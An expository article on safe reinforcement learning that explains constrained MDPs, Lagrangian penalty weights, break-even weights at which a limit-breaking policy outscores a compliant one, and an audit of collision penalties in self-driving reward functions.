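# Reward and constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning: when a policy that breaks its limits outscores one that keeps them

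## What are rewards, costs and limits in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a higher total reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, surgical robots and energy management, where a high total is rarely the only thing that matters. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second tally, the cost, which counts things that should stay rare or small, such as collisions or overheated motors. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit.

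A hypothetical hospital robot delivers medicine along the corridors. It earns points for each delivery, with more for faster ones, and its log records a collision each time it bumps into a trolley or a door frame. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, which for this robot is one shift. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its speed and direction from its sensor readings. The rule can set one speed and direction or give probabilities for several. Training consists of changing the policy.

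A policy's *return* is the total number of points it earns in a shift, averaged over many shifts. Its *cost* is the number of collisions in a shift, averaged the same way. The hospital also sets a *cost limit*, d, of two collisions per shift. A policy is *compliant* if its cost is at or below the limit and *violating* if its cost is above it. A violating policy's *overshoot* is the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, so a policy that averages five collisions per shift has an overshoot of three.

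Instead of keeping a second tally, the hospital could deduct a fixed number of points for every collision and train the robot on a single total. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the two tallies separate, partly because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which a further drop in cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. More deliveries, by contrast, are always welcome. A limit expresses this saturation point directly, while a fixed deduction rewards the step from two collisions to one exactly as much as the step from ten to nine.

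### The constrained problem

The standard formal model of ordinary reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is:

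maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where

J_R(π) = E_π[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T ]

J_C(π) = E_π[ c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ]

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the cost at step t, and T is the last step of the episode. E_π is the expectation, or the average over all the shifts π could produce, given chance events in the corridor and any randomness in the robot's own choices. Ray and colleagues use this version in their experiments, with c_t equal to 1 if the robot does something unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. Their test environments supply the costs, but the human designer has to choose d.

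Many papers discount rewards and costs instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), for example, multiplies the reward and the cost at step t by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and sums over infinitely many steps. Discounting often makes the mathematics easier, but it makes the limit harder to interpret. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a collision, so d is no longer a number of collisions per shift.

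In both versions the limit applies to an expectation. A robot that completes nine shifts without a collision and then hits twenty things in the tenth averages two collisions per shift, and if that pattern holds in the long run, its policy is compliant. Some variants of the CMDP replace the expected cost with a measure of the worst episodes. The plain expectation remains popular, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a reason that is more about convenience than safety: expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the same tools can estimate both.

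The formulation also assumes that some policy meets the limit, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states explicitly. If the corridor is so crowded that even the slowest robot averages 0.5 collisions per shift, no policy available to the hospital can meet a limit of 0.2.

The usual reference is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which studies a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits set by inequality constraints. Safe reinforcement learning uses the same structure but maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost.

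### The Lagrangian: a price on excess cost

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise one number and have no built-in way to respect a limit. The common remedy is to fold the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

This expression is the *Lagrangian*, and λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The bracket is the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so λ is the number of points the objective loses for each expected collision above the limit. At λ = 4, a policy that averages five collisions against a limit of two loses 12 points. At λ = 0, collisions don't affect the objective. Raising λ pushes the best available policy towards fewer collisions. Below the limit, the bracket is negative and the formula adds points, so at λ = 4 a policy that averages half a collision gains 6. The CMDP itself gives no bonus for staying well below the limit.

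*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog essay, explains why maximising L can solve the original problem. The argument can be framed as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy violates a limit, the opponent can raise λ without end, driving L to minus infinity. If the policy complies, raising λ either increases L or leaves it unchanged, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and L is the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the compliant policy with the highest return, which is the solution of the CMDP. The argument fails if λ is fixed in advance, because it requires λ to respond to the policy.

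In practice, designers use both fixed penalties and explicit limits. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and it stays fixed. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may earn more than careful driving. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. A fine set by hand is a *penalty weight*. The adjusted kind is best called a Lagrange multiplier, although many papers use λ for both. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the adjusted multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation", which rises while the cost is above its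 budget and can fall again once the policy has become cautious.

The designer still has choices to make when λ is adjusted automatically. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that users must often set λ's starting value and update speed by hand, and that results are sensitive to both.

The Lagrangian approach to CMDPs is older than its use with neural networks. Altman (1998) analysed it in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) credit a 2005 paper by Borkar with bringing it to actor–critic learning algorithms, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) then applied it to deep reinforcement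 learning in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward at every step and updating λ more slowly than the policy. Ray and colleagues combined it with PPO and TRPO, two widely used training algorithms, and those combinations became standard baselines.

### Hard and soft limits

A *hard limit* is one that the system may not exceed for any gain. If the hospital's rule is that the robot must never run into a patient, no number of quick deliveries makes up for breaking it. The system may exceed a *soft limit* if the gain outweighs the penalty. For example, the hospital may want the robot to stay below a certain noise level at night but still accept an occasional loud trip if the medicine arrives sooner.

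A limit can be hard or soft regardless of what it measures. The hospital could treat an average of two collisions per shift as binding, which would be a hard limit on an expectation. For many accidents, though, the average is the wrong quantity to limit. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) distinguishes a constraint on the episode from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every decision step, and calls the latter "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance".

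*FISAR* (2020) describes how a CMDP can express a rule of the second kind. The cost is 1 at every step that breaks the rule and 0 at every other step, with no discounting, and the limit d is set to zero. The number of violations cannot be negative, so its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Zero is therefore the only value of d at which a limit on the average also applies to every shift.

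The Lagrangian method blurs the distinction between hard and soft constraints. Spoor and colleagues note that it softens constraints during training, because a policy that breaks the limit merely scores lower. The hospital may consider a collision with a patient unacceptable, but the training algorithm only deducts points for it. Bista likewise notes that an agent with a fixed penalty of 100 points for a collision may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere is greater.

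### Three ways for one policy to beat another

Suppose training has produced five policies for the delivery robot. The limit is still two collisions per shift. The last column of the table gives a *scalarised score*, which combines return and cost into a single number, here the return minus 4 points per collision.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at a weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeper | 40 | 0.5 | 38 |
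| Steady | 70 | 2 | 62 |
| Brisk | 85 | 5 | 65 |
| Reckless | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Clumsy | 60 | 6 | 36 |

On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, Creeper sits at the lower left. A line from Creeper rises steeply to Steady, then more gently to Brisk, and is almost flat by the time it reaches Reckless. Clumsy lies below the line. Steady and Brisk both have higher returns and fewer collisions than Clumsy, and Steady has only a third as many. The four policies on the line form the *return–cost frontier*, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost.

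The slope of the frontier is the return gained per extra collision. It is 20 points between Creeper and Steady, 5 between Steady and Brisk, and 2 between Brisk and Reckless. Spoor and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how restrictive a limit is, since a slightly tighter limit reduces return much more where the frontier is steep than where it is flat.

A policy can also randomise between others, which gives an average reward and cost between theirs. If the hospital relaxed its limit to three collisions, the robot could choose at random before each shift, driving as Steady with probability two thirds and as Brisk with probability one third. It would average three collisions and 75 points, more than any of the five policies earns alone within that limit.

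In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies problems with several rewards at once, the basic way to compare policies is *dominance*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and strictly better on one of them. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), a thesis in that field, defines the frontier as the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Dominance requires neither a limit nor a weight and is hard to dispute, but it orders only two of the ten pairs among the five policies. Steady and Brisk each dominate Clumsy.

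A comparison by compliance ranks a policy that keeps within the limit above one that breaks it, and ranks two compliant policies by return. Steady beats Creeper because both keep to two collisions and Steady earns 30 points more. Ray and colleagues use the strict version of this rule, which ranks every agent that fails its constraints below every agent that satisfies them. Under that version, Creeper beats Reckless even though its return is less than half of Reckless's.

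The scalarised score depends on a weight but not on the limit. At a weight of 4, the order is Brisk, Steady, Reckless, Creeper, Clumsy. The full Lagrangian form would add 8 points (4 times the limit of two) to every row, leaving the order unchanged. OmniSafe's documentation omits this constant from its objective.

One policy dominates another if it is no worse on return or cost and better on at least one of them. As long as the weight is positive, the dominant policy always has the higher score, and it complies whenever its rival does. When neither policy dominates, the score and the compliance rule can disagree, as they do for Steady and Brisk. Steady wins under the compliance rule because Brisk averages three more collisions than the hospital allows, but Brisk has the higher score, 65 to 62.

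## How can a policy that breaks its limit score higher?

At 4 points per collision, Brisk outscores Steady because its return is 15 points higher and its three extra collisions add only 12 points of penalty. At 6 points per collision they would add 18, and Steady would score higher. The ranking reverses at exactly 5 points per collision, where the extra penalty equals the extra return.

### The break-even weight

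Call the violating policy A and the compliant policy B. Each has a return R and a cost C, and the score is the return minus w times the cost, where w is the penalty weight. A has the higher score when

R_A − w·C_A > R_B − w·C_B

Collecting the returns on one side and the costs on the other gives R_A − R_B > w(C_A − C_B). A breaks a limit that B meets, so C_A is larger than C_B, and dividing by the difference leaves the inequality pointing the same way:

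w < (R_A − R_B) / (C_A − C_B)

The right-hand side is the *break-even weight*, which is the slope of the line between the two policies on the chart of return against cost.

Some designers penalise only the overshoot, which brings the limit d into the score. B then loses nothing, A loses w(C_A − d), and A wins when

w < (R_A − R_B) / (C_A − d)

This bound is never lower than the first, because it ignores how far B's cost is below the limit. For Brisk against Creeper, which averages half a collision, the break-even weight is 45/4.5 = 10 on total cost and 45/3 = 15 on overshoot. For Brisk against Steady, it is 5 on both measures, because Steady's cost is exactly at the limit.

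A weight that ranks a compliant policy above one violating policy may not rank it above another. Steady scores higher than Reckless at any weight above 25/8, or about 3.1, but scores higher than Brisk only at weights above 5. Brisk is the milder violator, but its threshold is higher because it gains more return for each collision beyond Steady's.

### A published example

Spoor and colleagues report results that allow the same calculation. In one task, SafetyPointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. In one set of runs, with a cost limit of 10, they trained policies with two rules for adjusting λ. The gradient-ascent rule changes λ in proportion to the current violation, while the PID rule sets it from the current violation and its history. The PID policies averaged a return of 22.34 at a cost of 27.47, nearly three times the limit. The gradient-ascent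 policies averaged a return of 6.62 at a cost of 9.06, within the limit.

Penalising total cost: (22.34 − 6.62) / (27.47 − 9.06) = 15.72 / 18.41 ≈ 0.85

Penalising overshoot: (22.34 − 6.62) / (27.47 − 10) = 15.72 / 17.47 ≈ 0.90

With a weight of 0.5 on total cost, the violating policies score 8.6 and the compliant ones 2.1. With a weight of 1, the violating policies fall behind, at −5.1 against −2.4. The break-even figures are uncertain because each average covers ten training runs that varied a lot. If the compliant policies had earned one standard deviation more, 9.74 instead of 6.62, the first break-even figure would drop to 0.68.

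These weights are on a different scale from λ in the paper's experiments, although both multiply a cost. At each update, Spoor and colleagues compute the gradients of return and cost, which are the directions of policy change that would raise each fastest. They rescale the cost gradient to the length of the return gradient, so that λ = 1 gives the two equal influence whatever their units. In the original units, the equivalent weight is λ times the ratio of the two lengths. That ratio changes as the policy learns, so a λ of 0.85 in their experiments has no fixed relation to the 0.85 above.

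### What moves the break-even point

The break-even weight is measured in points per collision, so it changes if the points are rescaled or collisions are counted differently. If the hospital awards ten times as many points for every delivery, the break-even weight for Brisk and Steady rises from 5 to 50. A weight of 6, which used to favour Steady, now favours Brisk, although neither policy has changed. If the log instead counts every time step spent in contact, and each bump lasts five steps, the difference in their counts is five times as large and the break-even weight falls from 5 to 1.

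For the same reason, a weight that works on one task may fail on another. Tessler and colleagues tried to keep six simulated robots below 25% average motor torque and tested the same fixed weights on each. A weight of 0.1 lowered the torque of HalfCheetah, a running robot, to about 14%, but its reward fell from 2,989.5 without a penalty to −0.4. The same weight left the Swimmer robot at 32.8% and the Humanoid at 28.5%, both over the limit. Reward scale alone can't explain this, because Swimmer earned only 94.4 without a penalty, so a given weight should have affected it more than HalfCheetah. The robots presumably also differ in how much torque they need to move and in what the algorithm learns.

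Episode length matters when reward builds up step by step but the penalty for a violation is applied all at once. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would keep waiting. The learning agent loses a little reward for every moment without progress, and after a long enough wait the total loss exceeds the penalty for a collision, so driving into the obstacle scores higher. If the agent loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and a crash ends the episode with a penalty of 10, this happens after ten seconds. In their own design, Abouelazm and colleagues apply no penalty when an episode runs out of time, so that waiting at a junction is not discouraged.

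Accumulated reward can exceed a fixed penalty in the same way. If a car gains points for every metre it drives and loses a fixed number for a crash, it can make up for the crash by driving far enough. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a reward automaton, a small state machine that blocks any increase in reward once an unsafe situation has occurred. This prevents the car from offsetting the penalty with later points, but the penalty still has to be large enough to outweigh the points gained before the unsafe situation.

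Discounting shifts the balance between reward and violation toward whichever comes first. Suppose the delivery robot gains 10 points by cutting a corner, which causes one collision 200 steps later. Without discounting, the break-even weight is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the collision counts as 0.13 of a collision, and the break-even weight rises to about 75. If the collision came first and the 10 points came 200 steps later, the break-even weight would fall to about 1.3.

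Rare but severe accidents need penalty weights that can seem unreasonably large. Suppose a faster route through the hospital lobby earns one extra point per shift and adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious injury. The break-even weight is then 10,000 points per injury, so with a weight of 1,000 the lobby route still scores higher. Testing may not reveal the problem, because there is about a 90% chance that no injury occurs in 1,000 trial shifts. The faster route would then appear to earn more without adding any risk.

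### An audit of driving rewards

Penalties set far below break-even are well documented in self-driving research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They chose ten of these, arbitrarily by their own account, for closer study and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

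| Check | Problem | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of measuring outcomes | 13 of 19 papers clearly did this |
| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to people | 7 of 9 testable rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | All 9 testable rewards tolerated far more |
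| Learnable loophole | Unwanted behaviour earns extra reward | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car hugged the track centre |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair bills | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
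| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the length of a time step | 9 of the 10 closely studied papers |

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten closely studied rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher score.

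One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka on urban driving. At the speed with the highest reward, the car earned about 5 points every tenth of a second. A collision subtracted 10 points, so two tenths of a second of driving made up for a crash. On an assumed route of 125 metres, Knox and colleagues calculate a score of 601.5 for the crashing car and −50 for the parked car, which loses 0.1 points per step until time runs out. Without its collision penalty, the crashing car would score 611.5. The break-even weight for this pair is therefore 611.5 − (−50) = 661.5 points per collision, about 66 times the weight in the paper.

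Passing this check is not enough, since no car crashes with certainty. The third check asks how much risk of a crash makes driving exactly as good as staying parked. If G is the total reward of a trip and p is the probability that it succeeds, the *indifference point* is the p that solves

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. A crashing trip covers half the route, so

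kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

In 2018, Isele and colleagues used a reward for crossing intersections that gives 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Under Knox and colleagues' timing assumptions, a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1 and a parked car −1. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected score when 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, of crossings succeed, which is about five successes per crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so this equals one collision every 110 metres. A car that crashes once every 120 metres scores better than one that never moves.

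The most risk-averse reward came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and included a penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed. Its indifference point, the distance per collision at which driving and parking score equally, was 1.02 kilometres. (The crash score printed in the calculation, −515.71, is an error; the published result follows from about −2,342.) To approximate the collision rate of drunk teenage drivers, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions among US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from drunk driving. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy that crashed at 2,000 times this rate would still score higher by driving than by parking.

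The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards belongs to a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator can record every contact. The LeTS-Drive and Isele routes were also very short and ran through intersections or curves, where a car probably meets more hazards per kilometre than on an average road. Even so, these differences seem unlikely to add up to a factor of 2,000.

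### Why designers keep penalties low

The indifference equation also gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of safety. In the LeTS-Drive comparison, drunk teenage drivers travel roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. To move the intersection reward's indifference point to that distance, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000.

A penalty of that size may stop the car from learning to drive at all. A beginner that crashes on half its crossings averages −4.65 even with the original penalty of 10, which is worse than the −1 for staying parked. With a penalty of 180,000, driving scores higher than parking only if the car crashes less than about once in 100,000 crossings. Parking is therefore the better choice for a beginner, but a car that stays parked gathers no more experience of driving.

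*DriveMind* (2025) reports that two of its comparison systems, which were penalized for collisions but not rewarded for driving, settled at close to zero speed. Another, trained with large safety penalties, drove comfortably but often too cautiously. A system rewarded for progress and overtaking had more collisions.

Knox and colleagues accept that heavy penalties can trap a learner, but they don't think the task's definition should use a lower one. How well a penalty works during training depends on how well the car already drives, but the harm of a collision doesn't. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves. Alternatively, training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

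All eight groups that described their design process tuned the reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the weights and repeated this until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that this changes the problem to suit one attempted solution. The final weights reflect a particular algorithm, a particular amount of training and the situations the designer happened to test, and they may have quite different effects elsewhere. Tuning this way also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues make an exception for temporary rewards that only guide learning, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task should measure.

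### Driving rewards since 2021

Later reviews find many of the same practices. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that most of the papers they examined simply added the reward terms together. They also note that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other term. The only method they found for validating a driving reward was Knox and colleagues' set of checks, which they consider hard to do by hand in complex traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds that most studies use weighted sums.

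*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes the 2024 review as confirming the findings on risk tolerance and preference ordering, which seems too strong. The review documents similar formulas, but it cites Knox and colleagues for the claim that a crash can outscore waiting, and it offers no new calculation. The figure of 2,000 is best treated as a result about papers from 2017 to 2020.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, and the episode continues after a crash. An agent that collides once on the way to its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than the zero it would get for not moving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.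 If a parked car scores zero, driving has a higher average score under these end-of-trip rewards even when 60% of trips end with hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, provided the rest arrive. These are only part of the reward, and a safe reinforcement-learning agent may also have a separate cost to restrain it.

Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each agent's collision weight at random between 0 and 1, so no single break-even weight describes their system. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead sets a high collision penalty, which is meant to make avoiding collisions outweigh every other objective.

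Some designers now replace or withhold reward after a violation instead of subtracting a penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second chunks. A collision replaces the whole chunk's return with −5, so progress made earlier in the chunk no longer counts. In *RefineDrive* (2026), a trip earns reward for progress only if it meets the hard safety conditions, and every trip that meets them scores higher than every trip that does not.

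Scoring every unsafe trip below every safe one removes the break-even weight between single trips, but a policy's score is an average over many trips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsafe trip scores 0, a safe slow trip 1 and a safe fast trip 2. A fast policy that is unsafe on 40% of its trips then averages 1.2 and beats a slow policy that is always safe, which averages 1, even though the trips are ranked as intended.

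### A wrong weight or a worthwhile violation

A policy that breaks its limit can score higher because the penalty weight does not match what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written reward function is only an observation about the designer's aims, made with certain training situations in mind. The hospital may have chosen 4 points per collision while picturing trolleys in a quiet corridor at night. It never meant that penalty to apply to visitors at midday, and the robot cannot infer this from the reward.

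The weight may also be right and the violation worthwhile. Knox and colleagues point out that when two outcomes both matter, giving up some of one for more of the other can be an improvement. Saving fuel is a legitimate goal for a car, and with correct weights it should have a negligible effect on the number of collisions. To find such weights, they suggest expressing every outcome in money, and they note that the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If the hospital works out that a bumped trolley costs it 4 points' worth of repairs and staff time, then Brisk is better than Steady by the hospital's own valuation, and the limit of two collisions needs a justification.

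The break-even weight lets the hospital ask whether it would accept three more collisions per shift in return for 15 more points of deliveries. If it would, the limit is too tight. If it would need 60 points, avoiding each collision is worth 20 points to it, and the weight of 4 is far too low. If no number of points would be enough, the limit is hard, and a penalty per collision is the wrong way to express it.

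These explanations apply only if the violating policy actually scored higher. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only three reported the return their policies earned. The others used measures such as collision rates, which makes it difficult to tell whether a crash-prone car was following a bad reward or had failed to learn from a good one. Comparing the trained policy's score with that of a known compliant policy helps to distinguish these cases. If the compliant policy scores higher, the weight already favours it and the training is at fault.

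## Can a fixed penalty weight enforce a limit?

Steady outscores Brisk when the penalty weight is above 5 points per collision. However, a large weight may reduce collisions much further than the limit requires, and for some limits no weight makes the best compliant policy the only top scorer.

The smallest example has one state and two actions. Each time the delivery robot enters a corridor, it drives either fast or slow. A fast trip earns 1 point and has a cost of 1, and a slow trip has a reward and cost of 0. The average cost per trip may not exceed 1/2. If the robot drives fast with probability p, its average return and average cost per trip are both p. The best compliant policy is therefore p = 1/2, which earns half a point per trip on average.

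Now suppose the designer trains the robot on a single score, the return minus λ times the cost, and never changes λ:

p − λp = (1 − λ)p

If λ is below 1, the score rises with p, so the best policy is to drive fast on every trip. If λ is above 1, the best policy is to drive slow on every trip. Raising λ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore cuts the robot's average cost from 1, twice the limit, to zero. At λ = 1 every policy scores zero, so the fair coin scores the same as driving fast on every trip.

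### The right return without the right policy

The Lagrangian for the corridor is p − λ(p − 1/2), which equals (1 − λ)p + λ/2. The *dual function* D(λ) is the highest value this expression can take for a given λ. The best p is 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1, so

D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + λ/2

| λ | Best policy | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 1 |
| 0.5 | Always fast | 0.75 |
| 1 | Any | 0.5 |
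| 1.5 | Always slow | 0.75 |
| 2 | Always slow | 1 |

Every value in the last column is an upper bound on the return of any compliant policy, because such a policy's Lagrangian is at least its return, and D(λ) is at least the Lagrangian. The lowest value of D is the tightest bound. In the corridor it is 1/2, which is also the fair coin's return. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest value of D and the best compliant return, and it is zero here.

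*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a broad class of CMDPs. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition), such as driving slowly every time in the corridor. It also assumes that the designer can use any policy, including randomised ones.

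Return depends on the policy in a complicated way because each action affects which states come later. Paternain and colleagues simplify the problem by describing each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. The return–cost frontier therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. A standard result in convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero.

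Even with λ fixed at the value that the theorem suggests, the one with the lowest dual value, ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward can return a policy that breaks the limit. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call this approach the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in the same state, but a CMDP may have only randomised solutions. In the corridor, this approach gives λ = 1, and at that weight always driving fast ties for the highest combined reward, so an algorithm may return that policy.

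The theorem and the fallacy are compatible because the theorem concerns only the best return, while the shortcut needs a policy that earns that return within the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average, even playing rock every time. But an opponent who can adapt can exploit any strategy except the even mix. Similarly, every corridor policy has a Lagrangian of 1/2 at λ = 1, but only the fair-coin policy keeps that value when λ changes. If the robot always drives fast, raising λ to 2 lowers its Lagrangian to zero.

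Moskovitz and colleagues note an exception. When the limit is close to the lowest or highest achievable cost, a single reward function can give almost the right behaviour. If the corridor's limit were 0.01, for example, always driving slowly would lose only 0.01 points per trip.

### Why the best weight is a slope

If the hospital raises its limit slightly, the best compliant return increases by the slope of the frontier times the extra cost allowed, while the Lagrangian deducts λ times that extra cost. The robot therefore scores higher by exceeding the original limit if λ is smaller than the slope, and by staying below it if λ is larger. The policy at the limit can be optimal only if λ equals the slope there.

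In the corridor, the best return under a limit d is d for any d between 0 and 1, so the slope is always 1. The robot should drive fast on 10%, 50% or 90% of its trips when the limit is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, but the best λ is 1 in all three cases, so the designer's limit can't be recovered from λ.

With the five hospital policies, a fixed weight can enforce the limit of two collisions without giving up any return. Steady is at a corner of the frontier, where the slope changes from 20 to 5, so any weight between those values makes Steady the only top scorer. At a weight of 10, for example, Steady scores 50, while Creeper and Brisk each score 35.

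With a limit of three collisions, the best policy is a mix of Steady and Brisk that earns 75 points, but no penalty weight makes this mix score higher than every other policy. At a weight of 5, Steady, Brisk and every mix of the two score 60. At a slightly lower weight, Brisk scores highest and averages five collisions. At a slightly higher weight, Steady scores highest but earns 5 points less than the 75 possible within the limit.

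When a problem has finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight pieces joined at corners. A limit set by a regulation or an insurance contract will rarely fall on a corner. This matters less when the corners are close together, because a fixed weight can then yield a compliant policy just below the limit with little loss of reward.

The best policy may also depend on how often the agent starts in each position. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes an agent that starts on either the left or the right. Moving from left to right gains a point of the main reward but loses a point of a second reward, whose average must not be negative. Starting on the right earns a point of both. If only immediate rewards count and the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, it should move right on two thirds of those occasions. If it starts there 75% of the time, it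 should move on only one third. The best multiplier is 1 in both cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this dependence, because a single policy can be best for every starting position.

### Dents in the frontier

Randomising between policies fills in any dents in the frontier. Suppose the hospital doesn't let the robot choose its setting at random, and instead offers a third setting, "medium", which earns 0.4 points at a cost of 0.5. Medium is now the best compliant choice, because fast breaks the limit and slow earns nothing. But no weight selects medium, because it outscores slow only if λ is below 0.8 and outscores fast only if λ is above 1.2. The duality gap also rises from zero to 0.1, because the lowest value of D is still 0.5 but the best compliant return is 0.4.

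A fixed penalty can fail to enforce a limit even when its weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, if the frontier between the objective and the constraint is not convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which the aim is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. For a limit of 0.6, the lowest permitted value of cos(x) is 0.8, and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.75. Adding a fixed penalty of 0.75 sin(x) to cos(x) gives a total of 1.25 at the correct solution, the highest in the range, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. Whatever the penalty weight, the total is lowest at one of the two ends, so minimising it either breaks the limit (at x = π/2) or keeps sin(x) further below it than necessary (at x = 0).

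A hospital might have good reasons to refuse randomised decisions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that they are hard to explain and raise questions of accountability, for example in autonomous driving. But ruling them out can reduce the return by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

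Neural networks also restrict the available policies, though less obviously. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can closely approximate every possible policy, the loss is at most proportional to the approximation error. They illustrate this with a simulated agent that crosses a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they forced the agent to treat larger groups of neighbouring positions alike, the duality gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy. They acknowledge that most networks in use cannot approximate every policy, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

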